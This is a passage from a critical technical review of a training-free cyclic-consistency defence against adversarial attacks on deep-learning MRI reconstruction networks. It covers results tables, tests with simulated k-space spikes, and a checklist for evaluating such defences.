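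This failure is inferred, not observed. With several coils, the two lines no longer cancel exactly because each coil responds differently at the two positions, so the possible contrast is lower. The network must also treat both versions of the image as realistic, which is hard to satisfy when a bright line needs a matching dark line in exactly the right place. Real anatomy may have few places where this is possible.

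An experiment could test the claim that consistency implies a good image. The tester would take the objective that Buğday and colleagues use to insert a line, apply it to the corrected image instead of the network's first output, and record both the cyclic loss and the contrast of the false feature. A low loss with a visible feature would disprove the claim. Saberi and colleagues report no such experiment.

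### Stronger, unknown and differently shaped attacks

The other tests return to attackers who don't know about the correction. They show how well the method copes when the attack or the scan changes. All the scores are PSNR in decibels on attacked knee scans:

| Condition | Adversarial training | Cyclic method | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, ε = 0.01 | 33.99 | 35.14 | 36.57 |
| Doubled strength, ε = 0.02 | 30.91 | 33.25 | 33.42 |
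| Main test, budget unknown to defender | – | 34.72 | – |
| k-space attack, 5% of data norm | 33.37 | 34.21 | – |
| k-space attack, details unknown to defender | – | 33.73 | – |
| Random sampling | 32.22 | 31.82 | 34.12 |

When the attack strength doubles, the cyclic method's lead over adversarial training grows from 1.15 to 2.34 dB. This is a practical advantage, because its correction can use a larger budget while the adversarially trained network keeps the weights it learned at ε = 0.01. But the comparison favours the cyclic method, since the defender knows the new budget and nobody retrained the network for it.

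When the defender doesn't know the attack's budget, Saberi and colleagues start the correction at ε = 0.04 and lower it in steps of 0.01 until the cyclic loss stops improving. They then keep that budget and reduce the step size in the same way. This blind version loses only 0.42 dB, but the test was fairly easy because the schedule has at most four budgets and one of them is the attack's true budget. An attack with ε = 0.015 would fall between two of these values, and one with ε = 0.05 would be above the range.

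The blind version always limits the change to each pixel, even when the attack has a Euclidean budget in k-space. Saberi and colleagues argue that this is safe because a per-pixel limit of a given size allows every change with a Euclidean norm of that size. Their argument holds only if the two sizes are equal, and in the earlier example of a 320 × 320 image, 5% of the norm was 3.2, 80 times the starting limit of 0.04. The correction can still reach the clean input if the attack is spread evenly, because each pixel then changes by only 0.01, but it might not if the attack is concentrated in a few places.

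In the table, adversarial training did better than the cyclic method alone only under random sampling. The new sampling patterns might explain the cyclic method's lower score. The shifted regular patterns together cover every skipped line, but new random patterns can repeat some lines and miss others, so parts of the damage may never enter the second reconstruction. A stronger attack doesn't explain the score, because the attack did less damage under random sampling, leaving undefended MoDL at 22.30 dB instead of 16.30 dB.

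Having the fully sampled image did not help the attacker in these tests. After correction, the score was 32.55 dB when the attack used that image as its reference and 32.44 dB when it used the clean reconstruction.

### Other networks and imperfect scans

Saberi and colleagues also applied the correction to four other unrolled networks:

| Network | PSNR attacked (dB) | PSNR corrected (dB) | SSIM attacked | SSIM corrected |
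|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPDNet | 25.49 | 29.43 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent inference machine | 19.63 | 34.81 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| E2E-VarNet | 24.24 | 29.52 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent VarNet | 22.27 | 29.24 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The correction helped every network, but three of them reached only about 29 dB. The paper doesn't report their scores on clean scans, so some damage from the attack may have remained, or the networks may never have scored much higher. Remaining damage seems more likely for E2E-VarNet, because Sriram and colleagues' version averaged about 40 dB on clean multi-coil knee scans at R = 4. The test slices and training differed, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 10 dB.

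These results also complicate the explanation of why the method works. Saberi and colleagues stress that MoDL ends with a data-consistency step, but the recurrent inference machine has no such final step and still recovered best of the four. It passes the mismatch with the measurements to a learned network, which computes the image update. Some use of the measurements is probably necessary, but the form of the last step doesn't predict how well the correction works.

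The correction also helps a poorly trained network. It raised the score of a MoDL network trained for just one pass through the data from 18.04 to 30.19 dB. When the attacker used coil sensitivity maps from a different person, the corrected score was 34.52 dB, compared with 34.51 dB when the attacker had the right maps.

The second test gave the attacker inaccurate coil sensitivity maps but left the defender with correct ones. This made the attack harder and didn't test how the defence performs with wrong maps. In a real scan, software estimates the maps from the calibration lines, which noise, movement or an attack can alter. The defender would then use wrong maps in the network, in every simulated scan and in the final comparison. Even a clean scan might fail the cyclic check, and the correction would address a problem that isn't in the input.

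The method also worked outside MRI, on photographs of faces with 70% of their pixels missing. Under attack, the correction raised the average PSNR from 24.05 to 30.69 dB. For moving images of the heart, Saberi and colleagues report time and memory but no image-quality scores. Processing ten phases of the heartbeat together took about four times as long per step as processing a single phase and needed 66.5 GB of memory.

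### Simulated spikes in k-space

All the attacks so far make small changes to many values. Scanner faults can instead produce a few isolated spikes in k-space, for example when the power supply fluctuates or poor shielding lets in outside signals. Each spike adds a striped wave to the entire image, and strong spikes produce visible criss-cross stripes called herringbone artefacts.

Saberi and colleagues tested whether spikes too weak to see in the zero-filled image could degrade MoDL's reconstructions. They placed 25 spikes at random, mostly at low frequencies, and limited each to 6% of the largest k-space value. That value usually lies at the centre of k-space and represents the average brightness of a coil's image, so each spike adds a wave whose height is at most about 6% of that average. They then used ten PGD steps to find the spike strengths that would do the most damage.

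MoDL's images showed herringbone-like artefacts, which the correction largely removed. The average score after correction was 33.22 dB, with an SSIM of 0.94. The paper gives no average score before correction, so the size of the improvement isn't clear.

The spike disturbance is the most realistic in the paper because it is based on a known fault. It is still partly artificial, since the spike strengths are chosen to do the most damage, which wouldn't be the case with a faulty power supply. Repeating the test with random strengths would show how often ordinary spikes cause trouble. Another test could use raw data from a scanner with a real spike problem, where the tester doesn't control the number, position or size of the spikes.

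### A checklist for judging a training-free defence

These tests would make the evidence for the cyclic method, or for any similar defence, much stronger:

1. **Clean scans.** Report scores with and without the defence on the same unattacked scans, including the worst slices and annotated lesions.
2. **The final image.** Attack the complete defence, with the settings a hospital would use, and maximise the error in the image that a radiologist would see.
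3. **A thorough search.** Use several random starts and keep adding steps until the damage stops growing. Replace signs and rounding with smooth functions when computing gradients, and try at least one search that needs no gradients.
4. **The worst result for each scan.** Suppose one attack leaves two scans at 30 and 36 dB, and another leaves them at 36 and 30 dB. Each attack averages 33 dB, but an attacker who picks the better one for each scan gets 30 dB on both. Include attacks built for the undefended network and for other networks.
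5. **Signs of obfuscation.** Check all five, at the longest setting as well as the shortest. Treat a failed check as proof of a poor attack, but don't treat five passes as proof of a good defence.
6. **Unexpected budgets.** Test attacks that are stronger than the defence allows for, and ones that fall between the values it tries.
7. **Targeted features.** Try to insert a realistic tear and to erase a real one. Measure the error inside that region and have radiologists read the images without knowing which ones were attacked.
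8. **Networks without data consistency.** Test an ordinary U-Net, or state clearly that the defence doesn't cover such networks.
9. **Errors on the defender's side.** Use wrong sensitivity maps, disturbed calibration lines and sampling patterns that differ from those in training.
10. **A fair rival.** Retrain the same network at several attack strengths and compare it with the defence at equal clean accuracy. Count the computing time for both training and use.
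11. **Prospective scans.** Have the scanner actually skip the lines, instead of deleting them from a complete recording afterwards. Scan volunteers both ways in one session, and repeat the scans to separate the effect of the defence from movement and noise.
12. **Independent replication.** Give the code, trained weights and exact test slices to people who didn't develop the defence. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of the 13 defences and offered to share code or adversarial examples, all but one group replied, and every group that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.
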